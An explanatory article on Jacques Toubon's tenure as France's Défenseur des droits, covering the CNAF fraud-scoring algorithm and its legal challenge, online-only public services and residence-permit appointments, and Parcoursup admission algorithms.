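# Jacques Toubon as France's Défenseur des droits: online public services and algorithms, 2014–2020

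## The office Toubon led and its first case on data mining, in welfare control

Jacques Toubon headed the Défenseur des droits, France's independent authority for complaints about public services and discrimination, from July 2014 to July 2020. The French name refers to both the institution and its head. During his term, the office came to treat online-only administration, data mining and algorithms as questions of equal rights. It first examined data mining in full in a 2017 report on how benefit funds look for fraud.

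Article 71-1 of the Constitution provides for the office, and an organic law of 29 March 2011 sets out its powers. The office replaced the general ombudsman, the children's ombudsman, the equality authority HALDE and a commission on police ethics. Anyone who believes that a public service has infringed their rights, or that a public or private body has discriminated against them, can complain free of charge. The office can also take up a matter on its own initiative. At a hearing in April 2018, Toubon told deputies that the office had 93,000 files in 2017 and that some 500 volunteer delegates around the country handled 77% of them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 64*, 2018).

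Staff can demand documents and explanations, question people and mediate. The office can recommend that an authority change a practice and report back, and it can give opinions on bills. It can also submit observations to courts in other people's cases, which it did 137 times in 2017. It cannot order an administration to act. If an authority ignores a recommendation, the office can make a formal demand with a deadline and then publish a special report on the refusal, but it has no further sanction.

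Toubon had been culture minister and then justice minister in the right-wing governments of the 1990s. François Hollande, a Socialist president, appointed him on 17 July 2014 for a single six-year term. Critics, many of them on the left, doubted that a party veteran would be independent and pointed to his conservative votes on social questions as a deputy. Claire Hédon succeeded him in July 2020. In *Défenseur des droits*, Henri Clavier (2026) reported for the broadcaster Public Sénat that Parliament had approved François-Noël Buffet, a senator, as her successor in July 2026 by 43 votes to 39.

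Toubon signed the office's numbered decisions, each of which deals with a particular complaint or authority. The thematic reports come from the office as a whole, so their wording is not necessarily his, though he presented them to the press and defended them in Parliament.

Two laws matter for nearly all the office's work on algorithms. The first, of 27 May 2008, defines indirect discrimination as a provision, criterion or practice that looks neutral but is liable to put people at a particular disadvantage on a protected ground such as sex, origin or disability. Such a measure can be defended if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The law does not require proof of intent to discriminate.

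Under the Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016, an administration that uses an algorithm to make, or help make, a decision about an individual must tell that person so, explain the main rules on request, and publish the rules of its main algorithms. The Act has exceptions, including one for detecting offences, and Parliament later added another for university admissions.

The earliest items that the office later counted as its work on algorithms date from 2015. One is a guide to recruiting with digital tools without discriminating, which the office listed in 2020 among its earlier work. The other is opinion 15-25, from December, on station security.

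### How an error became a fraud

On 7 September 2017, the Défenseur des droits published *Lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, a report on how the fight against benefit fraud affects users' rights. Complaints about tougher fraud control had risen markedly since 2014, and the office questioned seven national bodies, among them the family benefits fund CNAF, whose local offices (CAFs) pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits. The office did not dispute that the state may look for fraud, but it thought the problem was smaller than public debate suggested. Detected benefit fraud came to €672.76 million in 2015, about 3% of all fraud detected by French authorities that year, and CNAF put the share of its claimants involved in fraud in 2016 at 0.36%. By comparison, people entitled to the minimum income, the RSA, had left nearly €4 billion unclaimed in 2010.

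Most of the report is about law and procedure, which readers need in order to understand the part on data mining. France had simplified benefit claims by letting people declare their own circumstances. The funds often checked those declarations only months or years after the first payment, by which time a small mistake could have grown into a large debt. Toubon told deputies in 2018 that this system made the funds suspicious and led to more checks.

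In 2017, the law did not clearly separate error from fraud. Article L. 114-17 of the social security code allowed the director of a family or pension fund to fine a claimant for an inaccurate or incomplete declaration, or for not reporting a change, without showing that the claimant had meant to deceive. Intent mattered only because it triggered a minimum fine. All the bodies the office questioned said they distinguished fraud from error. But CNAF had given its staff a decision grid under which some information, such as income, was considered impossible to get wrong, and a mistake in it was enough to infer fraudulent intent.

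That inference was unreliable because "income" meant different things for different benefits. One RSA claimant, whom the office called Bruno, had not declared his parents' help with shopping and training costs. His CAF took the repeated omission as proof of intent. The département, the local authority that finances the RSA, thought him honest on the same facts, and a court later held that repetition alone did not make the omission deliberate. In another case, a pension fund suspected a woman of fraud and refused her the old-age minimum because she had forgotten a savings account holding €27.78, which did not affect her entitlement.

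Under its agreement with the state, the farmers' fund, the MSA, had to detect €10.5 million of fraudulent overpayments in 2016 and €500,000 more each year until 2020. National targets were used in setting individual staff members' annual objectives, and their bonuses could depend partly on the fraudulent overpayments found. The office thought these targets were likely to encourage staff to label honest mistakes as fraud. It gave no figure for how often that happened, and its evidence here consists of complaints, which over-represent cases that went wrong.

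### How data mining picked people for checks

Funds used data mining to select claimants for checks. A fund starts from past files whose outcome it knows and looks for characteristics that went with an anomaly. It chooses a set of variables and fits a statistical model to determine how much weight each should carry. The fund then applies the model to current claimants. CNAF's model gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes a check more likely. *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association that later led the court case against the model, describes the score in detail.

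A high score can lead to a check, but CAFs also check files when their computer system, a caseworker or an outside partner detects an inconsistency (CNAF, 2026). The score does not establish an error, so a controller still has to examine the file. CNAF's protocol for this examination covers every point that can be checked and, with few exceptions, does not single out one benefit. Somebody with a high score because of one circumstance may therefore have to account for their whole situation.

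In 2017 the Défenseur des droits objected to two kinds of targeting, and the evidence for them differs.

The first was by place of birth. An internal CNAF circular of 31 August 2012 recommended targeting people born outside the European Union during checks. The office regarded this as discrimination prohibited by article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court has applied to social benefits since its *Gaygusuz* judgment of 1996. The legal point is strong and the circular is explicit, but it is an instruction to staff about whom to check. It does not show that birthplace was a variable in the scoring model, although the report discusses both under the heading of data mining.

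The second was by poverty, on which the office wrote more cautiously that having no job or only irregular work, and having little or no income, seemed to count as risk factors that set off alerts. Its main support was a study of CNAF's control policy by the sociologist Vincent Dubois and colleagues. In 2014 the share of RSA recipients was 40.6 percentage points higher among the people checked than among family-benefit claimants as a whole. That figure covers everyone checked, by whatever route, so it cannot isolate the model's contribution. The office concluded that the funds were indirectly targeting their poorest claimants. It cited a law of 24 June 2016 that had made particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation a protected ground.

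It also argued that targeting produces the results used to justify it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 claimants each have 50 incorrect files. If a fund checks 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, picked at random within each group, it should find about 20 incorrect files in the first and 5 in the second. Anyone who looks only at these totals will think the first group is four times as error-prone. If the fund then uses those totals to help decide whom to check next, the difference can persist or grow. A statistician can avoid this by training the model on randomly chosen files, so the objection applies more to how people read fraud totals than to every possible model.

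### The case for targeting

The national anti-fraud delegation (DNLF) coordinated fraud control across government and had encouraged all the funds to develop data mining. In a note on estimating fraud, which the office quoted, it acknowledged that purely random checks avoid the bias built into targeted ones. But it objected that random checks in very large numbers are hard to organise and expensive, and that they bring in less because they do not concentrate on the files presumed to be riskiest. CNAF's director at the time, Daniel Lenoir, answered worries about the rising totals by saying that detection was increasing, not fraud.

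CNAF's more recent defence, in its explanatory note on the model, puts errors before fraud and presents checks as a way to find and correct mistakes. CNAF still presents fraud detection as an achievement. In April 2026 it announced 29.2 million checks and €508.8 million of detected fraud for 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. However, those totals cover the whole control policy and don't show how much less random selection would find.

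The office conceded in 2017 that random checks were less effective, but preferred them because they treat claimants equally. The legal disagreement is over the defence in the 2008 law. Recovering public money is clearly a legitimate aim. Whether scoring every claimant is *necessary* depends on how much more it finds than a less discriminatory method would, and neither side quantified that difference in 2017.

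The office's recommendations reflected this uncertainty. It asked CNAF to end the targeting of people born outside the EU, but asked the DNLF only to begin considering alternatives to data mining. Its firmest demands concerned procedure. It wanted penalties to require fraudulent intent, fraud files to separate suspicion from proof, and suspensions of payments during an inquiry to have a maximum length. It also wanted claimants to be able to respond before a fund classified an overpayment as fraudulent.

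Parliament addressed the point about error but not the algorithm. Deputies tabled an amendment at the Assemblée nationale that would have barred any penalty unless intent was established. In January 2018 the chair of the committee examining a bill on trust in public administration opened a hearing with Toubon by recalling the office's proposal for a "right to make a mistake" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2018). The resulting law, of 10 August 2018, created such a right and rewrote article L. 114-17 to spare claimants who had acted in good faith. The Défenseur des droits (2023) counts it as a reform obtained after the 2017 report.

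In practice the gain was partial. Le Quotidien du Médecin's article *Prestation sociale, la chasse aux fraudeurs*, on a follow-up report by the office, describes mixed results and practices that the office still found objectionable. On 4 June 2020, near the end of Toubon's term, a parliamentary inquiry into benefit fraud heard him by video link, and its chair began with the 2017 report (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 11*, 2020). The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes how fraud control has become an industrial process and finds that an accusation of fraud still obstructs the right to make a mistake.

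### What became known of the CNAF model

In 2017 the office had to infer what was in the model from who got checked. Outsiders learned more only when La Quadrature du Net, after legal proceedings, obtained the versions CNAF had used between 2010 and 2018. CNAF refused to release the version then in use. Its reason, quoted in a memo by the union CGT Finances, was that fraudsters who knew the criteria could build files to get round them, which would harm public security.

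That argument has some force for information a claimant can easily misstate, but less for characteristics like age or disability, which people can hardly change to avoid a check. The secrecy also exposed a weakness in the 2016 transparency duty. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question to the solidarity minister, the deputy Paula Forteza asked how CNAF was applying the duty to tell people that an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them. A risk score comes before any decision on a benefit, so a fund can argue that choosing whom to check is not yet a decision of that kind, though the distinction makes rather little difference to a claimant who receives a demand for documents.

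The factors that emerged largely confirmed the office's suspicions about poverty. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF calculates 13 million scores a month, and low income, unemployment, and receipt of the RSA or the disabled adults' allowance all raise a score. In 2017 the office described poor people as *indirectly* targeted. If the model uses low income itself as a variable, the legal claim comes closer to direct discrimination on the ground of economic vulnerability.

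On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In case number 498440, they ask the court to annul an implicit refusal by CNAF's director dated 16 September 2024, and they want the algorithm banned. They object on data protection grounds to CNAF processing the personal data of all its benefit claimants to choose the few it will check. They also allege direct and indirect discrimination. In a reply of December 2025, they added that targeting single-parent families amounts to direct discrimination by sex, since women head most of these families.

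In October 2025, under Hédon, the office submitted observations to the Conseil d'État, its only way to be heard in court. These do not bind the judges. According to the claimants' account in the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the observations confirmed that the algorithm discriminates. The Syndicat is a lawyers' union and itself a claimant. If its account is accurate, the office went much further than it had in 2017, when it asked the authorities to think about alternatives.

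In notes of its ethics working group's November 2025 meeting, CNAF (2025) warned of a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe and said that a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid. La Quadrature du Net obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 in which, by the association's reading, CNAF recognised that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. Left-wing and green deputies in the Assemblée nationale meanwhile proposed an amendment under which checks would be random and ignore family situation, income and benefits received, unless facts pointed to fraud.

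CNAF kept the targeting but introduced a new version of the model in January 2026, alongside an ethics committee and a charter on algorithms that it presents as part of a strategy of trust. On 15 January, after years of refusal, it published the source code, but not for the version in use when the case began. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that older code, the "2018 model", on 28 January and had received no reply when it filed further observations in February.

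By then ten more organisations had joined, bringing the number of claimants to 25. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would also matter for scoring systems in other member states. In January La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. In November the association opened a separate case over CAF checks that the police request. La Quadrature du Net (2026) puts the number of these checks at several thousand a year. There was still no sign of a ruling on the scoring model in early December 2026.

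## Public services moved online: driving licences, residence permits and the 2019 report

On 6 November 2017, France's prefectures, the state's local offices, closed their counters for driving licences and vehicle registrations. People could then apply only through the website of the ANTS, the agency that issues secure documents. The change was part of a reorganisation that also covered identity cards and passports. According to the Cour des comptes (2020), the national audit court, about 4,000 staff had handled these four documents, and the government wanted to move some of those staff to work that was understaffed. The plan also cut 1,300 posts over three years, as the Défenseur des droits noted in *Dématérialisation et inégalités d'accès aux services publics* (2019), its report on online procedures and unequal access.

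The office received several thousand complaints about the two documents, which became one of the most common reasons people contacted it. It found that the website could not handle the demand, broke down often and had no effective way to correct a mistake. The designers had also overlooked some cases, such as vehicles with certain number plate formats. One buyer of a new car could not apply because the supporting documents came to 1.2 MB and the site accepted only 1 MB. Some people lost their jobs because they could not prove they were entitled to drive. In a question on the Assemblée nationale's website, a deputy quoted Bernard Dreyfus, who ran the office's mediation with public services, as describing a backlog of nearly 100,000 blocked documents.

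The project had also gone ahead without formal approval from the state's digital directorate, which ministries needed only for IT projects above €9 million. A few months before the launch, its estimated cost was €8.5 million, so the directorate gave only an unpublished opinion. By November 2017 the estimate had doubled to €17 million. The Défenseur des droits wanted the threshold lowered to €5 million, though a formal review would not necessarily have caught the faults.

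The interior ministry set up "digital points" in prefectures late and in a hurry. By October 2018 there were 313 of them, where young civic-service volunteers helped people apply. The volunteers stayed for six months to a year and could not see applicants' full files, so they often couldn't explain why an application was stuck.

Car dealers and driving schools that filed applications for a fee had dedicated computer channels and got through on 90% of their calls. This gave ordinary applicants a reason to pay for a service the state provides free. One woman mistook a private site with a French flag on it for the official one. She paid €204.76 in February 2018 and was later asked for €20 more to correct a document. In July the firm told her that her file was on hold because her vehicle's roadworthiness test had expired.

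Toubon responded formally in decision 2018-226 of 3 September 2018. According to the Défenseur des droits' *L'immatriculation des véhicules* (2023), the institution asked for more expert staff to handle registration, an emergency service that people could reach by email or on paper, and a way to contest rejected applications. Failing that, it wanted prefectures to reopen their counters until they had cleared the backlog. The authorities did part of this, clearing the backlog, fixing the main faults and refunding some users. But the ministry refused to offer an alternative to applying online, because it considered the digital points sufficient.

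In replies to the Assemblée nationale, the government defended the reform, arguing that most users found it simpler to apply from home. It reported 8.4 million online registration procedures by 3 December 2018 and more than two million online licence applications handled. These totals leave out anyone who could not start an application. The government conceded that the worst failures had been in registration, where complex rules and many special cases were harder to automate.

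### Why the office thought a website was not enough

The 2019 report, published on 17 January, covered the whole policy of moving services online. In October 2017 the government had launched a programme to put every public service online by 2022. The Défenseur des droits called this process inevitable and fundamentally good for the quality of public services, but objected to procedures that people could complete only online.

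The office argued that public services remain bound by the principles of continuity, equality and adaptability when they move online. Continuity means meeting the public's needs without interruption, which an online-only service fails to do when its website is down. Equality requires the same rules for people in the same situation, and the office held that an online-only procedure breaches this principle when some of them have no usable internet connection. Adaptability allows an authority to change how it provides a service, as long as people keep normal access to it.

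The office also relied on article L. 112-8 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, under which people *may* send an application electronically. It read this as a right for users, not a power for administrations to require online applications. In 2016 the data protection authority, CNIL, had also stressed that electronic applications under these rules were optional. The wording supports this reading, but a right to apply online does not in itself prohibit closing the counter, and the courts later had to decide how far the state could go in requiring online applications.

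### How people lost rights

According to the report, 541 communes had no internet or mobile coverage. It cited a consumer association's estimate that 0.7% of the population, nearly 500,000 people, had no access to a fixed internet service. In communes with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, more than a third of people lacked a good connection. Also, 19% of people had no computer at home and 27% had no smartphone.

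Missing an electronic notice could have serious consequences. The state employment agency struck off a man for missing two appointments, although he lived in an area without coverage and had not received the emails and texts in time. In Guadeloupe, a couple aged 75 and 86 stopped receiving their disability allowance. Their family benefits office (CAF) had sent the notice of suspension to their online account, but they had no computer or internet connection. By the time they went to the CAF, the deadline to appeal had passed. In both cases the authority gave way after the Défenseur des droits intervened.

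The office had already tried to protect people who had an internet connection but could not pay for it. In its opinions 16-01 of 6 January 2016 and 16-09 of 7 April 2016, on the bill that became the Digital Republic Act, it proposed extending to the internet the protection against disconnection that existed for telephone service. Parliament did so in article 108 of the act. An operator can restrict the service while a subscriber seeks help with unpaid bills, but must keep email and online services usable. The state began with a one-year trial in two départements in January 2017. Two years later, the office found no published evaluation and asked the government to apply the measure everywhere.

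Errors in online forms could also block applicants who had a good internet connection. A man with refugee status applied for the minimum income, the RSA, on the CAF website. He had to select "French" or "foreign". When he chose "foreign", he had to state whether he had been resident for more than five years. He answered no because he had been a refugee for less than a year, and the site displayed a message that he was not eligible.

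That was wrong in law, because refugees are exempt from the five years' prior residence generally required of foreign applicants. The form did not account for the exemption, so every recent refugee who answered honestly would get the same result. The man complained to the Défenseur des droits, which alerted CNAF. On 3 August 2018 CNAF added a line beside the question telling refugees to tick "yes".

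This got refugees through the form, but only by having them give a literally untrue answer. It also depended on one applicant knowing or suspecting that the website was wrong. Someone who believed the message would probably have given up, and the office would never have heard of the problem.

The report gives other examples of the same fault. Some benefit sites could not accept bank details from another EU country, although the law allowed payment there. People on sick leave could not register online as jobseekers, even though the rules allowed it. The office recommended that designers provide for every situation the law recognises before a procedure goes live.

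### The queue for residence permits

The hardest cases concerned foreign nationals who needed a residence permit. The office estimated that about 30 prefectures required them to book an appointment online before applying. Each prefecture released a limited number of slots, some at midnight on Sunday, and the site blocked further requests once the slots were taken. People tried for weeks or months to book, and those whose permits expired in the meantime could lose their jobs and benefits or face detention.

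These applicants also had trouble proving that they had tried. In decision 2020-142, which Toubon signed on 10 July 2020, days before his term ended, the Défenseur des droits (2020) explained that the site asked for a person's name only after they had selected a free slot. If there was none, they could not identify themselves and got no receipt. The prefecture therefore had no record of their attempts and could not tell how many people were failing to get through.

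When the office asked the prefect of Seine-Saint-Denis, north-east of Paris, about several such people, he replied that he had no information because they had not yet applied, and that they should book online. In October 2018 he also refused to give them appointments any other way, saying this would treat users unequally.

Both sides were appealing to equality. The office was asking for another route open to everyone, not a favour for people who find an influential intermediary, to which the prefect could fairly object. The online system was already unequal, because people with constant internet access had a better chance of getting a slot. The Défenseur des droits cited a 1997 opinion of the Conseil d'État on the University of Rennes II, which had admitted students to some courses in the order in which they connected through Minitel, a French network that predated the web. The judges found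 this unequal because applicants had different equipment and connections.

Applicants who went to court got mixed results. In February 2018 the administrative court in Montreuil ordered an appointment within 15 days for a man who had tried to book one. It accepted an email, a letter and data from a robot that checked prefecture sites for free slots as proof of his attempts. The robot belonged to the Cimade, an association that helps migrants. In March the court held that a two-month wait was not unreasonable, and in April it found another applicant's evidence insufficient. The court in Melun accepted proof of attempts over several months, often screenshots. In another case that the office followed, a judge rejected a claim because the screenshots were not legible enough.

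In November 2019 the Conseil d'État ruled that the code and a 2016 decree on online services gave applicants the right, but not the duty, to apply electronically. Prefects themselves had made online booking compulsory. After this ruling some prefects changed their practice, including the prefect of Seine-Maritime, who allowed applications by post. On 10 June 2020 the Conseil d'État confirmed that a person without legal status who could not get an appointment could ask an urgent-applications judge to order one.

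Adding a non-digital route does not by itself create more appointments, and the prefect of Hérault told the office that he did not have the staff to increase them significantly. The 2019 report had acknowledged that access problems for foreign nationals came from a lack of resources and long predated the websites, though moving the queue online made it harder to see. Decision 2020-142 therefore asked for more staff where counters were already overwhelmed, as well as for non-digital routes. It also asked prefects to drop online booking where the wait exceeded two months, and not to order the removal of people who had been unable to apply.

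### What worked, and what the office wanted

The office discussed the benefits of going online at length. In 2017 more than 20 million households declared their income on the tax website. In one official survey, three out of four people who had dealt with an administration in the past year had done so online, and 90% were satisfied. But a survey of completed procedures leaves out people who gave up. In the office's own 2017 survey, 12% of users said they abandoned procedures when they ran into difficulties.

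The 2019 report's best example of successful online administration was the *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people in low-paid work. Take-up reached an estimated 73%, well above the government's projections. The Défenseur des droits accepted that the online application had helped, but gave more credit to automatic payment to people who already received an earlier benefit, an online calculator, a large publicity campaign and a simpler procedure. People could still apply on paper at a counter.

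The 2019 report contained 35 recommendations. The main one was a law guaranteeing that no administrative procedure would be available only online. The office also wanted:

- a protection clause, so that an authority could not hold users responsible when a technical fault stopped them from completing a procedure;
- a dated receipt in the user's name for every connection, which people could use as evidence in an appeal;
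- paper notices for decisions that grant, change or end a right, unless the person had expressly agreed to electronic ones;
- time to correct mistakes in an online application;
- permanent help for users, paid for with part of the savings from going online.

The receipt would have solved the problem of proof in the appointment cases if the site identified people when they connected. The protection clause would have helped the car buyer with the 1.2 MB file. Neither would have helped someone without an internet connection much, so the office put the non-digital alternative first.

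### Toubon on the retreat of public services

Toubon's own remarks were more political than his office's reports. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jacques Toubon, défenseur des droits* (2018), he told deputies in January 2018 that digital services had made things worse where they replaced counter staff. He understood why a CAF director told to cut spending by 5 or 10% would install machines, but thought they did not suit about a quarter of the population. He also doubted that the government could restore trust while cutting budgets, and suggested that the two aims might even conflict.

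Presenting his annual report on 12 March 2019, Toubon said public services were retreating from what users needed, Le Quotidien du Médecin (2019) reported. The *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") had been protesting across the country that winter, at first over fuel taxes. Le Figaro (2019) reported him as saying that citizens who felt abandoned could end up expressing their anger in the street, as the *gilets jaunes* had. According to Tendance Ouest's *Au Havre, le défenseur des droits appelle à réhumaniser les services publics* (2019), on a visit to Rouen and Le Havre on 4 and 5 April he traced the retreat to a policy that had begun about thirty years earlier. He had been a minister himself during part of that period. He called on people to question the policy, stop it or find an alternative.

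Toubon's last annual report as Défenseur des droits, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2019* (2020), recorded 103,066 complaints to the office in 2019, 7.5% more than the year before and 40.3% more than in 2014. These figures cover everything the office deals with, from discrimination to police conduct, so they don't measure the harm done by online procedures.

### What became of the recommendations

Toubon's successor, Claire Hédon, published a follow-up report, *Dematerialisation of public services*, in 2022. She credited the state with a major effort on connections, training and help for users. But complaints were still rising, and an estimated 13 million people had difficulty with digital technology, the same number as in 2019. More broadly, she criticised administrations for passing their own work on to users, who now had to equip themselves, learn the procedure and avoid mistakes.

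In July 2023 the office listed the reforms it had obtained, most of which added services. The most visible was the opening, from January 2020, of France Services centres, which offer local help and each bring together at least nine public bodies, including the tax office and the family benefit funds. Users could also sign in to more than 700 services with a single account, and pay tax bills and fines of up to €300 in cash at a tobacconist's. According to *La dématérialisation* (2023), the Défenseur des droits was still waiting for measures that would limit what an administration could require of users: a guarantee that no procedure would be online-only, paper notices, and a general right to time for corrections.

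On 3 June 2022, the Conseil d'État ruled that the state may make an online procedure compulsory, as long as users keep normal access to the service. For residence permits, it required the state to help applicants and to provide another route for those who still could not apply because of the way the site was designed or worked. The same list counts this ruling as a success, but summarises it more broadly, as holding that an online-only procedure with no alternative infringes users' rights.

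A decree of 22 March 2023 amended the immigration code to provide an alternative to applying online. Applicants can use it only after they have been unable to apply through the website, whereas Toubon's office had wanted everyone to be free to choose from the start.

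## Parcoursup: the dispute over how universities sort applicants

Applicants for a first-year place in French higher education also have to use a single national website, Parcoursup, which opened in January 2018. The complaints the Défenseur des droits received about it that year were more about how universities handled applications than about using the site.

### From drawing lots to ranking files

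Parcoursup replaced Admission post-bac (APB), which the higher education ministry had created in 2011. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the constitutional court's commentary on a later ruling, describes both systems. Under APB, selective courses chose their own students and the system only recorded the result. Ordinary university degrees are in principle open to anyone with the baccalauréat, the school-leaving qualification. When one had more applicants than places, a national algorithm ranked them by their académie (education district), then by how high they had placed the course on their list, then by family situation. It broke any remaining ties with random numbers, in effect drawing lots.

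APB applied the same rules to everyone, which left little room for favours, but it took no account of what people had studied or how well they had done. On 30 August 2017 CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to correct the system. CNIL objected that software alone decided where people could study, when the data protection act prohibited basing such decisions solely on automated processing. It also objected that people who contested the result got a standard letter with no information about the algorithm. In December the Conseil d'État added that a university could draw lots only exceptionally, to separate a limited number of applicants.

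The law of 8 March 2018 moved the ranking of applicants to the universities. For each course, a commission examines the applications and proposes a ranking, and the head of the institution decides. For an oversubscribed non-selective degree, the university must consider how well each applicant's plans, previous studies and skills fit the course. It can accept applicants or put them on a waiting list, but cannot refuse them outright.

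The national algorithm then adjusts each ranking to respect a minimum share of scholarship holders and, for some courses, a maximum share of applicants from outside the area. Offers go out in the adjusted order, and when someone turns down a place, it is offered to the next person on the list. Applicants can normally make ten choices, which they do not rank.

The ministry published the national code on 21 May 2018, the day before the first offers. The code uses rankings the universities have already made, so it does not show why a university ranked one applicant above another. For this reason, Jacques Grosperrin, the senator in charge of the bill, had predicted in January that publishing it would be of very limited interest.

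A so-called local algorithm is usually a spreadsheet. In the ministry's version, which half of all courses used in 2019, the commission gives coefficients to marks from school reports and the baccalauréat. It also scores the form that the applicant's teachers fill in, and must add its own mark after looking at the file. Members can change marks by hand if they leave a comment. Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee thought "algorithm" was the wrong word for this, but the coefficients do produce a preliminary ranking and determine the order in which the commission looks at the files.

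### The exemption for local criteria

Under the 2016 transparency duty, universities would have had to publish the rules of these tools. The 2018 law exempted them, in the last paragraph of part I of article L. 612-3 of the education code. To protect the secrecy of the teaching staff's deliberations, it treats the general duties as fulfilled if applicants know that they can ask for the criteria used on their application and the educational reasons for the decision. They can ask only after the decision, within a month of a refusal, which is too late to help them choose where to apply.

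The government had proposed the clause, drawing on a 2016 ruling that protected the secrecy of exam juries. Several senators were uneasy, and one, Stéphane Piednoir, said Parliament was replacing a criticised national algorithm with rather opaque local ones. Frédérique Vidal, the higher education minister, persuaded Grosperrin to withdraw an amendment requiring universities to disclose how their local algorithms worked, arguing that the government's text already did what he wanted. A few weeks later the Senate voted, in a separate bill on data protection, to delete the clause, but the Assemblée nationale restored it in April.

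### Toubon's inquiry

The complaints came from Pierre Ouzoulias, a senator for Hauts-de-Seine; Stéphane Troussel, then head of the Seine-Saint-Denis council; and a group of unions and associations including the students' union UNEF and the parents' federation FCPE. They suspected that the most popular courses were sorting thousands of applications by formula, with secret weights, and sometimes without anyone looking at the individual files.

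The office questioned Vidal, the ethics committee and the association of university presidents. On 8 November 2018 it also wrote to eight institutions in the Paris académie to ask how they had chosen their students, and half of them replied. In decision 2019-021, which Toubon signed on 18 January 2019, the Défenseur des droits (2019) reported that one Paris university had used an algorithm to help its commissions. The office had not observed any fully automated sorting, but most of the universities it had asked had not supplied the details. This is weak evidence that a person read every application, since those that gave no details may have sorted applicants automatically.

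The office had firmer evidence on what applicants could find out beforehand. One Paris law degree listed only one local expectation, a preference for applicants who had taken the general track at school. Another listed none, and said its commissions could consider marks, motivation, teachers' opinions and any other qualitative element. Applicants could not tell from this whether mathematics counted as much as French, or whether either counted more than motivation.

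Vidal replied that algorithms were neither compulsory nor systematic, and that they only produced a preliminary order for the commission to work from. She considered the right to ask for reasons afterwards a real improvement on the old system. She mainly argued that commissions need some secrecy to be independent. If the law removed that secrecy, she said, human involvement would shrink and universities would move towards automated decisions.

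This argument has some merit. A commission that has announced its coefficients may hesitate to depart from them for an unusual candidate, because applicants it rejected could compare the formula with the result.

Toubon answered that the secrecy of deliberations covers what a commission thinks of a particular candidate. Publishing the criteria and how they are applied does not reveal that opinion or prevent anyone from examining each file individually. His argument is strongest for the preliminary ranking, which applies the same coefficients to every candidate before the commission discusses any files. It is weaker if a commission adjusts the coefficients after seeing who has applied, because choosing them is then part of the deliberation.

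Toubon recommended changing the law and regulations so that all information on how local commissions process and assess applications, including by algorithm, would be public before they allocated places. He gave the minister two months to report back.

### When a lycée stands in for an address

The complainants also believed that some commissions favoured applicants from prestigious lycées, the schools that prepare pupils for the baccalauréat. French law prohibits discrimination by place of residence in education. Toubon linked lycée to residence through the school map, which assigns pupils to a lycée according to where they live, apart from exemptions and vocational lycées. A commission that marks down applicants from a particular lycée is therefore mostly marking down people who live near it, which can be indirect discrimination even though the criterion looks neutral.

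The effects of that assignment can differ greatly between neighbouring areas. According to Le Café pédagogique's *Seine-Saint-Denis* (2026), 6% of young people in Seine-Saint-Denis have access to a socially advantaged lycée, compared with 100% in Paris.

Vidal said she had found no university course that used the lycée as a "systematic" criterion, and that the ministry's spreadsheet did not allow it. She knew of one Paris university that used its own tool to take the lycée into account, so as not to penalise applicants from certain Paris lycées with a reputation for harsh marking.

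The best argument for considering an applicant's lycée is that marking standards differ between schools, so comparing raw marks is unfair to pupils whose teachers mark strictly. A correction based on good data about marking might therefore be defensible under the 2008 law. But a lycée's reputation is not good data, and a correction limited to certain Paris lycées does not help pupils at strict schools elsewhere.

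Toubon did not accept any use of the lycée, even as a secondary factor, to reject applicants from schools considered less prestigious. He was more careful about calling the practice discriminatory, writing that using the lycée "can" amount to discrimination if it leads to candidates being excluded because of where their school is.

In the clearest case, a Paris university admitted that some of its commissions had given a fixed bonus to applicants from all Paris lycées. The commissions had misunderstood information from higher authorities and thought the university itself had to enforce the limit on applicants from outside the area. The national algorithm already applies that limit, so the bonus gave Parisians a second advantage.

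An invented example shows how much a small bonus can matter. Suppose a commission scores applicants out of 20, with 70% for marks and 30% for the teachers' assessment. Two applicants, one from a lycée in Paris and the other from a lycée in nearby Saint-Denis, both have 15 for marks and 12 for the assessment, so each scores 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 12 = 14.1. A bonus of 0.5 for attending a Paris lycée raises the first applicant's score to 14.6. If 200 other people score between 14.1 and 14.6, the two applicants are now about 200 places apart. The applicant from Saint-Denis would have needed marks of about 15.7 to draw level.

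Vidal wanted to study whether Parcoursup could make applications anonymous. Toubon replied that anonymity should cover the applicant's place of residence, and that the study should also consider prohibiting commissions from taking the applicant's lycée into account, though he did not yet ask for such a ban.

### Who got an offer

The limit on outside applicants was controversial even where universities applied it correctly. The complainants pointed to Paris courses that reserved only 1% of places for people from outside the area. Vidal said that the "area" for many oversubscribed courses already covered the whole Paris region, and that the limit for other courses in Paris averaged 36%. She also said that 64.8% more pupils from the Créteil académie, which includes Seine-Saint-Denis, had received an offer from Paris than in 2017. But the number of Créteil applicants who accepted an offer had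 barely changed (−0.4%), and Toubon asked the ministry to find out why. The ministry decided to treat the whole region as one area for non-selective degrees.

Toubon also wanted more consistent quotas for scholarship holders. The minimum was around 2% in some Paris law degrees, though others admitted up to 32%. The quotas still cause problems. RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports that the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute, found that some courses do not reach their quotas while some candidates get excessive priority. Toubon also asked for a study of applicants with vocational and technological baccalauréats. In 2018, 86% of vocational applicants received at least one offer, compared with 98% of general-track applicants.

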